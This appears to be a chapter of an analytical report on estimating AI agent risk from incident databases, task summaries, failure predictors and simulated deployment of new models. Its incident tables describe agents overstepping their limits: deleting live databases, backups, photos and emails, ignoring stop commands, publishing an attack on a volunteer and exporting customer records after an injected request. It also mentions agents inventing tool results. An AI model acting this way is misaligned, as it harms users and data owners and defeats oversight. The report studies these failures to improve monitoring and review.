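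The severity ratings for these 75 incidents are even less informative, because they measure impact on national security. They put 33 incidents at "negligible", 39 at "minor", three at "substantial" and none at "severe", but a 96% share of negligible or minor ratings is not evidence that autonomous vehicles rarely do serious harm. Even the fatal crashes of a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018 are not rated "severe". One of the three "substantial" incidents is a set of allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

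### Exposure, delay and attention

The number of incidents in a public collection is roughly the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per task × share of incidents that someone records

The number of recorded incidents is the product of the number of tasks, the incident rate per task and the share of incidents that the press reports, and the collection doesn't show these separately. Suppose recorded agent incidents double in a year in which agents do four times as many tasks. The incident rate may have halved while the share reported stayed the same. The rate may also have stayed the same while the press lost interest and reported half as large a share, or it may have risen while that share fell by more than half.

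Abraham and colleagues used California's mileage figures to calculate a rate of incidents per autonomous mile. They counted 39 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) and 23.4 million autonomous miles between December 2020 and November 2024, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly number of incidents was flat, while the rate per mile seemed to fall. They conclude that growth in driving, not worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. The data fit that conclusion, but the fall in the rate could be due to chance (p = 0.274), and the mileage covers only California, while some of the incidents happened elsewhere.

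Reporting delays distort the counts for the most recent months, which are usually the ones people care about. Vehicle incidents took an average of 170 days to reach the AIID. Abraham and colleagues fitted a delay curve with a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports pulled up the average. For incidents involving deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people), the median delay since 2021 was one day. Analysts can correct for delay by estimating what share of a month's incidents has arrived so far. If the usual share is a fifth, they multiply the count by five, which was the largest correction in the deepfake analysis. Each extra report then adds five incidents to the estimate. The correction also assumes that reports will keep arriving at the same speed as in the past.

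Attention is harder to correct for because it can both follow harm and help people discover it. In the deepfake data, months when web searches for "deepfake" were one standard deviation above average had 88% more incidents than expected from the spread of deepfake software and the passage of time, though the uncertainty was large (p = 0.121). Publicity about recorded incidents can also lead people to submit more. Early in 2026 a post on the AIID's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later the *Guardian* ran an article whose headline described the post as a study. A reader who then looked for such fraud would presumably have found more of it to submit.

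### Heavy-tailed coverage

A few incidents receive far more press coverage than the rest. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used language models to find 264,776 reports of specific AI incidents among several hundred million news items, then grouped the reports into 54,386 incidents. The average incident had 4.87 reports, about 30% had only one, and the most covered had 151. Among the heavily covered incidents, the number with n reports fell roughly as n^(−2.53), so the chance of an incident having more than n reports fell roughly as n^(−1.53).

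In the notation used above for losses, this is a heavy tail with ξ = 1/1.53, or about 0.65. The value doesn't describe financial losses, because Zhang and colleagues counted news reports. They interpret the pattern as uneven attention. Applying this ξ to losses anyway, with u and σ both at $100,000, would give a reasonable-looking but unsupported 0.16% chance that a severe loss exceeds $10 million, or one such loss in about 155 years for the invented company.

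Estimating losses from coverage requires knowing how the two are related. Suppose the number of reports is proportional to the loss raised to some power b. The tail index of the losses, ξ, is then 0.65/b. If coverage grows in proportion to the loss, b is 1 and ξ stays at 0.65. If it takes a loss four times as large to double the coverage, b is 0.5 and ξ is 1.3, which would make the average loss infinite unless something limits the size of losses. If b is 2, ξ is only about 0.33. Coverage may also depend mostly on how famous the people and companies involved are, in which case it couldn't be used to estimate ξ.

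The number of incidents in RiskNet depends on how the software groups reports. Zhang and colleagues add a report to an incident only if their classifier matches it to every report already there. When they tried a looser rule, chains of partial matches merged more than 260,000 reports into a single incident. The strict rule instead splits some incidents into several groups. In a test with 351 known incidents it produced 476 groups, so RiskNet's total of 54,386 incidents is probably too high. RiskNet also gives each incident one of four risk levels, but the model that assigned them was right only 54% of the time on test cases.

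### Why severity ratings cannot be averaged

The MIT AI Incident Tracker has more detailed ratings. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reports that each incident has a rating from 0 to 5 for each of ten kinds of harm, including physical, financial and environmental harm and loss of privacy. Each kind has separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the rater infers from the description, for a total of 30 ratings per incident. In June 2026 the Tracker covered 1,498 incidents, of which 1,166 had a rating of 1 for direct financial harm and ten had a rating of 5.

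These ratings are ordinal. A 4 is worse than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be the same size as the step from 1 to 2. Averaging the ratings treats all steps as equal. Suppose three incidents in one task class are rated 3, 3 and 3, and three in another are rated 1, 1 and 5. The first class has the higher average, 3 against 2.3. But if each level stands for a loss ten times as large as the one below, from $1,000 at level 1 to $10 million at level 5, the average loss is $100,000 in the first class and about $3.3 million in the second. In that case the average ratings put the classes in the wrong order, and a reader couldn't detect the error from the ratings alone.

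Replacing the levels with larger numbers doesn't solve the problem unless the numbers come from data. Abraham and colleagues gave their vehicle incidents weights of 1 for negligible, 3 for minor, 10 for substantial and 50 for severe. The three substantial incidents then make up 17% of the total weight. If each were weighted 100 instead of 10, they would make up 67%, and the ratings provide no basis for choosing between the two weights.

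Giudici and colleagues want to compare kinds of harm without assuming that the steps between severity ratings are equal. One of their measures plots the cumulative share of incidents against the rank of the rating and takes the area under the curve. If straight lines join the points, this area equals (average rating + 0.5)/6, so it ranks kinds of harm exactly as the average does. A kind of harm with every rating at 1 would score 0.25, and direct environmental harm scores 0.2499. Their other measures show how unevenly incidents are spread over the severity levels. Environmental harm comes first on these and malicious content last, almost the reverse of the first ranking. A kind of harm can score high on these measures because nearly all its incidents are at the same low level. Giudici and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't mean greater severity, so it is hard to justify their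 suggestion that high-scoring categories may deserve closer attention.

The share of incidents at or above a given level is a safer measure to report because it requires no assumption about the distances between levels. For direct financial harm, ten of 1,498 incidents were at level 5.

### What 695 agent incidents have in common

The circumstances of an incident may be more useful than its severity rating for deciding what to review. Wang and colleagues studied these circumstances in 695 incidents from AIAAIC and the AIID. They began with 3,754 records, picked out 950 candidates by product name, tag and title, and checked each against its news sources. A random sample of the records they passed over suggests that the search missed about 230 relevant incidents, or roughly a quarter of all relevant incidents.

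An incident counted as low autonomy if a person took part in each step, and as high autonomy if the agent led the work while the person delegated, approved or watched. One incident could also involve several of the 12 defined kinds of failure. The table shows the seven that bear most directly on permissions, visibility and reversibility.

| Kind of failure | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
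|---|---|---|
| The agent went beyond what the user had delegated | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Access or authority granted for one purpose spread to others | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
| The user could not tell what the agent was doing | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |
| Nobody noticed the error before it had further effects | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| The failure was visible, but there was no time to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
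| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| Nobody could undo or properly correct the result | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |

Agents exceeded their instructions in the same share of incidents at both levels. The largest difference is how much time people have to react. A chatbot's wrong answer usually does no damage until a person acts on it, but an agent may finish a damaging action before anyone looks.

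Wang and colleagues warn that these counts describe what people reported, not how often each failure happens, and they draw no conclusions from the differences. This caution is justified. The high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent, so the table partly compares old systems with new ones. The lower share of unnoticed errors at high autonomy might mean that agents' errors are easier to see, or that unnoticed ones never reached the press. The coding also groups agents whose plans a person approved in advance with agents whose work a person saw only afterwards. The table therefore can't show whether approval helps, which is one of the main things the invented company wants to know.

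Wang and colleagues conclude from the incidents that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how an organisation sets up an agent as well as on the model. This is plausible, but it remains an interpretation because nobody ran the same model on the same task under different set-ups. They recommend making this comparison in future evaluations.

Neither AIAAIC nor the AIID has fields for the facts this work needed most: how much autonomy the agent had, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether there was an approval step, whether anyone could undo the result, and who was harmed. Wang and colleagues had to work out the level of autonomy from news stories. Several of these facts would be known before a task starts and could go into a task summary. Because the collections omit them, an analyst can't look up which kinds of task have gone wrong most often.

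### Did earlier agent incidents point to later ones?

A record of incidents is useful for prediction if earlier cases would have helped someone anticipate later ones. The agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 allow a rough test. The table lists nine that Wang and colleagues describe, based on public accounts.

| Year | Task and agent | What the agent did | Weakness in access or checks |
|---|---|---|---|
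| 2025 | Coding for a company founder (Replit) | Deleted the live database | It had live access, and only an instruction told it to change nothing |
| 2025 | Clearing a project's cache (Google Antigravity) | Deleted a whole drive partition | The command bypassed the recycle bin |
| 2025 | Fixing a bug (Amazon Kiro) | Deleted an environment, causing a 13-hour outage | It inherited an engineer's access and avoided a two-person sign-off |
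| 2026 | Tidying a desktop (Claude Cowork) | Deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos | The user could not see which files it was removing |
| 2026 | Routine work in a staging environment (Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6) | Deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds | An access token meant for managing domains also allowed deletion |
| 2026 | Acting on a Meta safety researcher's inbox (OpenClaw) | Deleted more than 200 emails | Stop commands from her phone had no effect |
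| 2026 | Exploring a gym's booking system (Claude Opus 4.6) | Removed another member from a waiting list | It could not restore the member's place |
| 2026 | Contributing code (OpenClaw) | Published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code | It could publish outside the project |
| 2026 | Reconciling accounts at a financial firm | Exported 45,000 customer records after a deceptive request | No one had to approve the export |

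Six of the nine agents deleted files, messages or systems, often during work most people would call routine. Several had more access than the task needed, and in most cases nobody had to approve the damaging step. At the end of 2025, an analyst who knew the first three cases could have proposed flagging any agent that can delete live data without approval. That rule would have flagged the agents in three of the six 2026 incidents, or four if removing someone from a waiting list counts as deletion. It would have missed the published attack and the exported records.

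The rule would have needed accurate information about permissions, which might not have been available. The Cursor agent was working in a staging environment, where companies test software before release. Its summary would probably have mentioned a token for managing domains but not that the token also allowed deletion, because nobody seems to have realised that it did. The invented company would have put this task in class B (code changes in test environments), although the agent could do the kind of damage expected in class D.

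Such a rule is easy to overrate in hindsight. The same analyst would have known about other incidents from 2025 that suggested different rules. An office vending agent gave away stock until the venture went broke, a customer-support agent invented a company policy, and OpenAI's Operator bought a dozen eggs for about $31 when a journalist had only asked it to find cheap ones. A rule about purchases or statements to customers would have seemed just as sensible, and we pay less attention to those rules now because we know which incidents came next. Wang and colleagues also chose the cases in the table to illustrate kinds of failure, so vivid examples like deleted databases may be more common there than among agent failures in general.

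A feature that many incidents share may be just as common in tasks that go well. Suppose nine out of ten recorded agent failures involved permission to delete data. If 30% of all agent tasks have this permission, the failure rate with it is (0.9/0.3) / (0.1/0.7), or 21 times the rate without it. If 80% of tasks have it, the ratio falls to 2.25. If 95% have it, tasks with the permission fail less often than tasks without it. Public collections contain no sample of successful tasks, so readers can't tell from them which of these cases applies.

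The six incidents of 2026 may also be fewer than six independent events. Three involved Anthropic's Claude models and two involved OpenClaw. If a weakness in the shared model or software caused the incidents in each group, there were only three independent events. The upper end of the 95% interval for the expected number would then be about fourteen times the lower end, instead of about six times. But incidents that share a model don't necessarily share a cause, and the public accounts describe different immediate problems, such as an access token with too many permissions in one case and files the user couldn't see in another. Publicity may also link the incidents, if reports of one deleted database made journalists more likely to write about the next.

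The invented company can avoid hindsight bias by writing down and dating its rule now, counting how many current tasks the rule flags, and then checking the rule against later incidents. A rule that flagged every task in classes C and D would cover three of the company's four severe failures, but it would also flag 50,000 tasks a month, 25 times as many as the company can review.

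## Predicting failure and harm from task summaries

A rule that flags every task in classes C and D uses only the task's class. Task summaries contain more information and are available before an agent starts work, so the company could use them to narrow the 50,000 tasks flagged each month towards the 2,000 that its staff can review. An analyst would record a few features of each task, group tasks with similar features, estimate how likely the agent is to fail in each group, and separately estimate how much harm a failure could cause.

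### Features to record

The table lists six features and their values for the summary "Refund a duplicate charge; may read orders and issue refunds up to $500."

| Feature | Question | Refund task |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | What can the agent read and change? | Reads orders, issues refunds |
| Permissions | Does its access go beyond what the task needs? | Unknown |
| Reversibility | Can someone undo the result? | Partly, if the customer returns the money |
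| Money | How much can one action move, and how many times can the agent repeat it? | $500 each, number unknown |
| Outside recipients | Can money or information leave the company? | Yes, money |
| Ambiguity | Does the request make the target and limits clear? | Mostly |

One wrong refund costs at most $500, so a severe failure would take more than 200 of them. The analyst most needs to know whether the agent could issue that many in one task, which the payment system should show. Information about any permission should come from the system that grants it, because people can be wrong about an agent's access, as they were about the Cursor agent's token for managing domains. If nobody knows the answer, the entry should be "unknown", not "no". Anthropic gave Claude a similar option, "not inferable", when it had Claude classify tool calls.

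Incident studies support most of these features. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) sorts 199 incidents by root cause. In 27 of them, an agent took a high-impact action for which a person would have needed a confirmation, a limit or a narrower scope. In another 27, the agent went beyond its task, and in 25 it acted on the wrong environment, path, recipient or amount. The largest group, 82 incidents, involved instructions from an untrusted source, so an analyst should probably add a seventh feature, whether the agent reads material that outsiders can write. Two people assigned the root causes from summaries of the reports. One of the paper's authors checked 30 at random and agreed with all of them, but by the rule of three the error rate could still be as high as 10%.

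Reversibility matters because many losses are permanent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. Among the reports that make clear whether recovery was possible, 23% involve total data loss and 17% partial loss.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) has the advantage of drawing on 20,574 real coding sessions rather than reported incidents. It found only 11 episodes in its most severe class of damage, or 0.07% of the episodes in which an agent departed from what its user wanted. In most of the 11, an agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority, for example by finalising a release without confirmation. Nine affected the state of the whole project or something outside it. Among the 1,361 episodes in the next class down, 76% of the damage was to the code or the task at hand. Eleven cases are few, but they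 suggest that an agent's reach beyond its immediate work is a better indicator of severity than the type of work.

A harmless request can become dangerous if it is ambiguous. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests agents on vague instructions for running and updating software, where the agent must decide what to act on and how far to go. An agent that guesses wrong can delete the wrong branch of a project or restart the wrong system. Agents sometimes ask first, and clarifying a vague or incomplete request made up 13% of the reasons Anthropic found for its coding agent, Claude Code, stopping during a task. A company could record those questions to find out which of its standard requests are unclear.

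### Grouping similar tasks

Using every feature to define the groups would leave too few tasks in each to tell which groups are safer. Six yes-or-no features have 64 combinations, and the company had four severe failures in a year, so at least 60 combinations would have none. If its 12 million tasks a year were spread evenly, each combination would have 187,500. By the rule of three, a group that size with no failures could still have a failure rate as high as 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. That is almost exactly the observed rate in class D, the company's most dangerous class, so the company couldn't reliably conclude that the group was safer.

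The analyst should split a class only when there is a reason to expect a large difference between the resulting groups. For example, payments with a bank-enforced cap belong in a separate group from payments without one, regardless of the failure counts, but refunds in euros and dollars can probably stay together. The analyst can also use features to make a starting estimate for a group with no failures of its own.

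### Predicting whether an agent will succeed

An assessor is a model trained on past results to predict how an AI system will do on a task. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, write it as

R̂(r | π, μ) ≈ Pr(R(π, μ) = r)

Here π describes the AI system, μ describes the task, R is the scoring function and r is a possible result. For the invented company, π would be its agent, μ the features in the table, and r either "severe failure" or "no severe failure". The assessor can be as simple as a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability.

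Tešić and colleagues warn that these weights depend on the mix of tasks in the training data. If nearly all past payment tasks also had unclear instructions, the regression couldn't separate the effect of payments on failure from the effect of unclear instructions. Its predictions could then be badly wrong once people wrote clearer payment requests.

Several recent studies use item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing exams. Each agent has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty β:

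P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

An agent has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and an 88% chance when its ability is higher by 2. In its basic form, the theory can rate only tasks that agents have already attempted.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, extended it to new tasks. They used public results for coding agents on four benchmarks to estimate the difficulty of each task. They described each task in numbers, using an embedding (a language model's numerical representation of a text) and another model's ratings on 15 questions, such as how easy it is to check the result. They then trained a linear regression to predict difficulty from these numbers. For a new task, the predicted difficulty and the agent's known ability give a probability of success before any agent attempts the task.

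Ge and colleagues measured the quality of these predictions by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave a randomly chosen successful attempt a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems. On tasks from this set that were not in the regression's training data, the AUROC was 0.841.

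A predictor that used only each agent's average success rate, and no information about the tasks, reached an AUROC of 0.718. This works because the data include both strong and weak agents, and a random success is more likely to come from a strong one. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, found the same effect across 17 benchmarks, where giving every task the same difficulty still produced 0.715. Such a predictor wouldn't help a company with a single agent, because every task would get the same score and the AUROC would be 0.5.

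The regression's inputs also included the correct solution and the tests that check it, which an operator wouldn't have. With only the description of the problem, the AUROC fell to 0.786 using the model's ratings and 0.755 using embeddings. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) likewise relies partly on properties of the correct fix. On two benchmarks with no tasks in the training data, Ge and colleagues reached AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.74, compared with 0.57 and 0.64 for predictions from the model's average success rate alone.

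Krsteski and Meyer used a stricter test that ignores differences between agents. They compared the predicted and actual order of task difficulty within each benchmark, using a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation was 0.399 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmark and 0.225 when it did not. Using only the length of the description gave about 0.1. The signal is real but weak, and it is weakest for new kinds of task, where the company has no record of its own to use instead. However, Krsteski and Meyer estimate that the predictions need only a twenty-fifth of the text processing required to run each task ten times.

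### Hard tasks, weak models and bad runs

An agent can fail because the task is hard, because its model is weak, or because something went wrong in that particular run. A high AUROC does not show which of these a predictor has detected. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two software tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. The agent succeeded nine times on one and once on the other. Suppose each run's score is its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. Pairing each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes gives 100 pairs. The scores put 81 pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order, and 18 are ties. The AUROC is therefore 0.90, even though the scores cannot distinguish a good run from a bad run of the same task, because both get the same score.

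*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) found this pattern in real data from seven models. A score based only on how often other models had failed the same task reached an AUROC of 0.92. Predictors that read the first part of the run reached about 0.62, and adding them to the difficulty score and the model's identity did not measurably improve prediction. The difficulty score isn't available for a new task because it requires results from 16 other models, but it shows how much of the variation is between tasks.

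Shi and Assunção also examined repeated runs by two older models. Differences between tasks explained 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between runs of the same task by the same model explained 42%. A task summary could not have predicted that 42%, because it is the same for every run of a task.

Predictions from realistic inputs vary a lot in accuracy. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues got an AUROC of about 0.6 in two large collections of runs using only the text of a software problem and the name of its project. In a third collection, covering ten kinds of work, the kind of work and a difficulty level together gave 0.826. The benchmark's designers had assigned the difficulty levels by judgment, which suggests that asking a knowledgeable person how hard a task is may be more useful than analysing its wording. But the collections also differ in other ways, so this comparison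 is only weak evidence.

Knowledge about tasks is the right kind of information for choosing what to review. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that this knowledge helped them decide where to use computing time. Stopping runs early helped only if a monitor could rank runs of the same task with an AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93, but early monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55. Similarly, task summaries may help the company decide to review supplier payments before password resets, but they can't show which of 100 identical supplier payments went wrong.

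### From failure to harm

All these studies predict whether an agent will complete its task, not whether it will do severe harm. An agent that pays a forged invoice does harm even though it completes its task, while an agent that gives up on an invoice fails but probably does little harm.

*SEAM* (2026) shows that agents can frequently cause harm in work they are able to do. It tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks where the danger is apparent only if the agent connects information from different screens. The open-weight and flagship agents took the harmful action in 71% to 92% of tasks without extended reasoning and in 18% to 52% with it. They also completed at least 92% of matching harmless tasks, so a predictor of difficulty would presumably have rated the harmful tasks as easy. Proprietary models did harm far less often, but they also left more of the harmless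 tasks unfinished.

The company therefore needs a separate estimate of consequences. Suppose a difficult code change in a test environment has a 40% chance of failing, and a failure would cost at most $2,000. A routine payment has a 0.5% chance of failing, but a failure could cost up to $1 million. The code change is 80 times as likely to fail, but only the payment could fail severely. If every failure caused the maximum loss, the expected loss would be $800 for the code change and $5,000 for the payment.

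*AURA-Eval* (2026) makes the same separation when it varies test scenarios. One set of ratings covers severity, including what the action directly produces, whether other people or systems depend on what it changes, and whether a check could intercept it. Another covers how hard the risk is for the agent to notice. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) adds that the kind of harm does not determine its severity. For example, a privacy breach can be a draft that someone can still delete or a disclosure to outsiders that nobody can take back.

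An analyst can start by calculating the largest loss a task could cause, which is the largest loss per action times the number of actions the agent can take before something stops it. If the payment system blocks an agent after 50 refunds of up to $500 each, the agent can lose at most $25,000 through refunds, and reviewers looking for severe failures can skip the task unless the agent has other dangerous permissions. This figure is a worst case, so it can't replace mean severity in the formula for expected harm. But analysts can calculate it without records of past losses and use it to rule out many tasks.

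Incident reports are a poor guide to how severe failures usually are. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), nearly 60% of reported incidents with coding agents had high or critical severity. In the 20,574 ordinary sessions, 0.07% of episodes fell into the comparable class. The two studies define severity differently, but much of the gap probably exists because people rarely report small problems. An assessor trained only on incident reports would learn to expect most failures to be severe.

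Few studies try to predict harm before or during a run. *AgentHazard* (2026) comes closest to using task summaries. It gives safety classifiers a task's instructions, split into steps that each look harmless, but not the agent's actions. No classifier flagged more than 5% of the harmful tasks from the first step alone, and the best flagged 27% when given all the steps. Classifiers that look for bad intent may do even worse on honest requests that go wrong, because the tasks in this test had a harmful purpose. The detection rates also don't measure how often the classifiers would flag harmless tasks.

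*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao et al., 2026) trains a model to read an unfinished run, predict what might happen next and judge whether to block the agent. Across four benchmarks, attacks succeeded or other unsafe outcomes occurred in 7.1% of cases with this model, 23.0% on average with six other safeguards and 39.7% with none. The prediction step seems to matter, because training the model without it raised the rate on a benchmark of long tasks from 7.5% to 21.1%. But the model needs part of the run as input, so it can't rank tasks in advance. The tool results in the training data were also invented by a language model, and 55% of the examples were unsafe or potentially unsafe. Results from such a mix are weak evidence about work in which one task in millions does severe harm.

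### Risk scores made by a model

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy applied part of this procedure to real traffic. Claude scored each tool call, in context, for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant that the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high score meant that it seemed to be working independently. Anthropic then clustered similar actions and averaged the scores in each cluster.

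| Cluster of actions | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building hidden ways to steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Checking the health of a system | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Most actions had low risk scores, and few clusters combined high risk with high autonomy. Anthropic expects that many of the riskiest clusters were security tests rather than real attacks.

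The risk scores reflect consequences, and the study has no data on how often the actions failed. The order in the table mostly makes sense, but the score for cryptocurrency trading seems low, given that it can lose a lot of money quickly. Claude may have judged the trades to be small or simulated. A company that relied on such a score could miss the difference between a $50 trade and a $5 million one, so it should record the amount as a separate feature.

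Anthropic describes the scores as useful for comparing actions, not as precise measurements, so averaging them has the same problem as averaging the severity ratings of incidents. Averaging also hides rare dangers. If 99 actions in a cluster score 1 and one scores 10, the average is 1.09. Anthropic also left out clusters with too few actions or customers, which is reasonable for a public study, but a company looking for rare failures should keep its unusual tasks and look at them first.

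The shares with safeguards (80%) and with a person involved (73%) need similar care. When Anthropic checked classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a case as having no person involved, but it sometimes found a person where there was none. The true level of human oversight is therefore probably lower than these figures, and an analyst who used them to estimate the share of failures stopped would underestimate the rate of failures that get through.

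The 0.8% of actions that looked irreversible is also a share of tool calls, not of tasks. If each task took 20 tool calls, between 0.8% and 16% of tasks could include at least one such action, depending on how concentrated those actions were. A company that scores single actions should combine the scores by task before deciding what to review.

### What summaries leave out

Suppose a marketing agent has the task "Send the spring campaign draft to the email platform." This summary would look harmless even if the agent had copied confidential prices into the draft an hour earlier, just as it would if the draft contained only public ones. *LatentRiskBench* consists largely of such cases. Its core has 100 pairs of workflows that end in the same action, which breaks company policy in one workflow and is acceptable in the other. The two workflows differ in the information that has built up, the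 destination, the approvals in place or whether the agent is still pursuing the user's goal.

A checker given only the final action and the policy detected 9% of the violations. A checker that also had the earlier steps and records such as approvals and data labels, and used them to work out the current state of the workflow, detected 96%. Access to the earlier steps was not enough on its own, since a rule-based safeguard that used them without working out the state let 92% of the violations through.

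The 9% is low because the benchmark's designers built these 100 risky workflows so that no single action reveals the violation. It doesn't mean that 91% of real risks are hidden. Unlike the final action, a task summary would include the purpose and permissions but lack the details of what the agent was about to send. The experiment shows which information a checker needs, but not how well a summary-based predictor would do.

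A test of the same method on a real e-commerce marketing agent better shows how it works in practice. Over four weeks, 8% of workflows ended in a violation. The residual risk, the share of risky workflows in which a violation remained, was 61%. One reason for the difference is that some drafts contained restricted information but had not yet been sent. Working out the workflow's state raised the detection rate by 49 percentage points. It cost about $0.0028 per action, so the invented company could check one final action in each of its 50,000 class C and D tasks for about $140 a month, if it kept the necessary records.

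Some of the facts missing from a task summary concern who authorized an action. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a command to delete a user's account, which looks the same whether the user asked for it or a hidden instruction in a document caused it. A summary can record that the agent will read outside documents, but not what they will contain.

In *SEAM*, adding a one-sentence warning to the user's instructions reduced harmful actions to between 1% and 22% for all the general-purpose models in the main comparison. The agents could evidently act on the danger when someone pointed it out. But a user who knew about it would normally have mentioned it or changed the request, so the tasks with the most misleading summaries are likely to be those where the user noticed nothing wrong. The company can reduce this problem by updating the features during a run, for example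 when an agent opens restricted data, gains a new permission or adds an outside recipient.

### Why most flagged tasks are harmless

Even a good predictor produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Its sensitivity is the share of failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other tasks that it leaves alone. Suppose one task in 100,000 ends in a severe failure, which is 30 times the invented company's rate, and a predictor has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Applied to a million tasks, it gives these results:

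| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe failure | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No severe failure | about 50,000 | about 950,000 | 999,990 |

The predictor catches eight of the ten failures, but only about one in 6,250 flagged tasks is a failure. That is still 16 times the average rate, because the predictor flags 80% of failures but only about 5% of all tasks. A manager might discard the predictor after looking only at the false alarms, or expect far too much from it after looking only at the 80%.

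Reviewing 2,000 tasks chosen at random from all the tasks would find 0.02 failures on average, or one in 50 such periods. Choosing them at random from the flagged tasks would find 0.32, or about one in three periods. Reviewing the 2,000 tasks with the highest risk scores should find more. If the scores of failures and of other tasks both follow normal distributions with the same spread, it would find about 3.5 of the ten failures. This estimate is optimistic because it depends on the extreme ends of the two distributions, where there is little data to check the assumption.

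AUROC does not depend on how rare failures are, so a high value can hide this problem. Under the same assumption, a predictor with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity has an AUROC of about 0.96. A predictor with an AUROC of 0.841, the figure for software tasks, would catch about 41% of failures at the same specificity, and the 2,000 riskiest tasks would include, on average, 0.7 of the ten failures. Nobody has shown that task summaries can predict severe harm even that well.

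The invented company already has a rule close to the one in the table. Flagging classes C and D covers 5% of its tasks and three of its four severe failures, so the observed sensitivity is 75% and the specificity is 95%. One flagged task in 200,000 was a severe failure, which is 15 times the company's average rate. The specificity is well established because it is estimated from millions of tasks, but the sensitivity is estimated from four failures and has a 95% interval of 19% to 99%. Measuring a sensitivity of about 80% to within ten percentage points would take roughly 61 severe failures, or 15 years at the company's present rate.

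## Replaying past traffic through a new model

The company will replace its model many times in those 15 years, and waiting for each new model to fail in use would be slow and possibly expensive. Deployment simulation can give an estimate before release. OpenAI published the most thorough test of this method in June 2026.

### How it works

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes five steps to follow when model Y is in use and the developer plans to release model X.

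1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it, including Y's answer. The part that remains is a prefix.
2. Have X write the next answer to each prefix, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search X's answers, with an automated auditor, for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
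4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones and write a grader for each, which is a set of instructions that tells another model how to recognise it. Then freeze the graders. The share of answers that a grader flags is the forecast for X.
5. After release, run the same graders on X's real conversations and compare the rates with the forecasts.

If the developer changed a grader between steps 4 and 5, nobody could tell whether the model's behaviour had changed or only the measurement. For example, OpenAI reported serious misbehaviour in 0.01% of internal coding tasks for GPT-5.5 and later in 0.135% for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had expanded its list of categories from six to 11 between the two reports.

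The method simulates only one answer per conversation. Williams and colleagues tried longer simulations in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement.

### The test on ChatGPT traffic

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying information removed. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The sample left out conversations with attached files, as well as traffic from business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and software that calls the models directly. It therefore excluded most of the traffic that would resemble the invented company's work.

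For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine were conduct such as inventing a tool's results. The team registered forecasts before the model's release in March 2026, then improved their software and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, one day before any of them looked at the real rates. Their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

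Two simpler methods served as baselines for the simulation. One was OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts" test, which uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that every rate would be the same as under the previous model.

The challenging-prompts test covers nine kinds of disallowed content, so three releases give 27 cases. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall.

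| Actual change in the rate | Cases | Simulation right | Challenging prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 | 9 |

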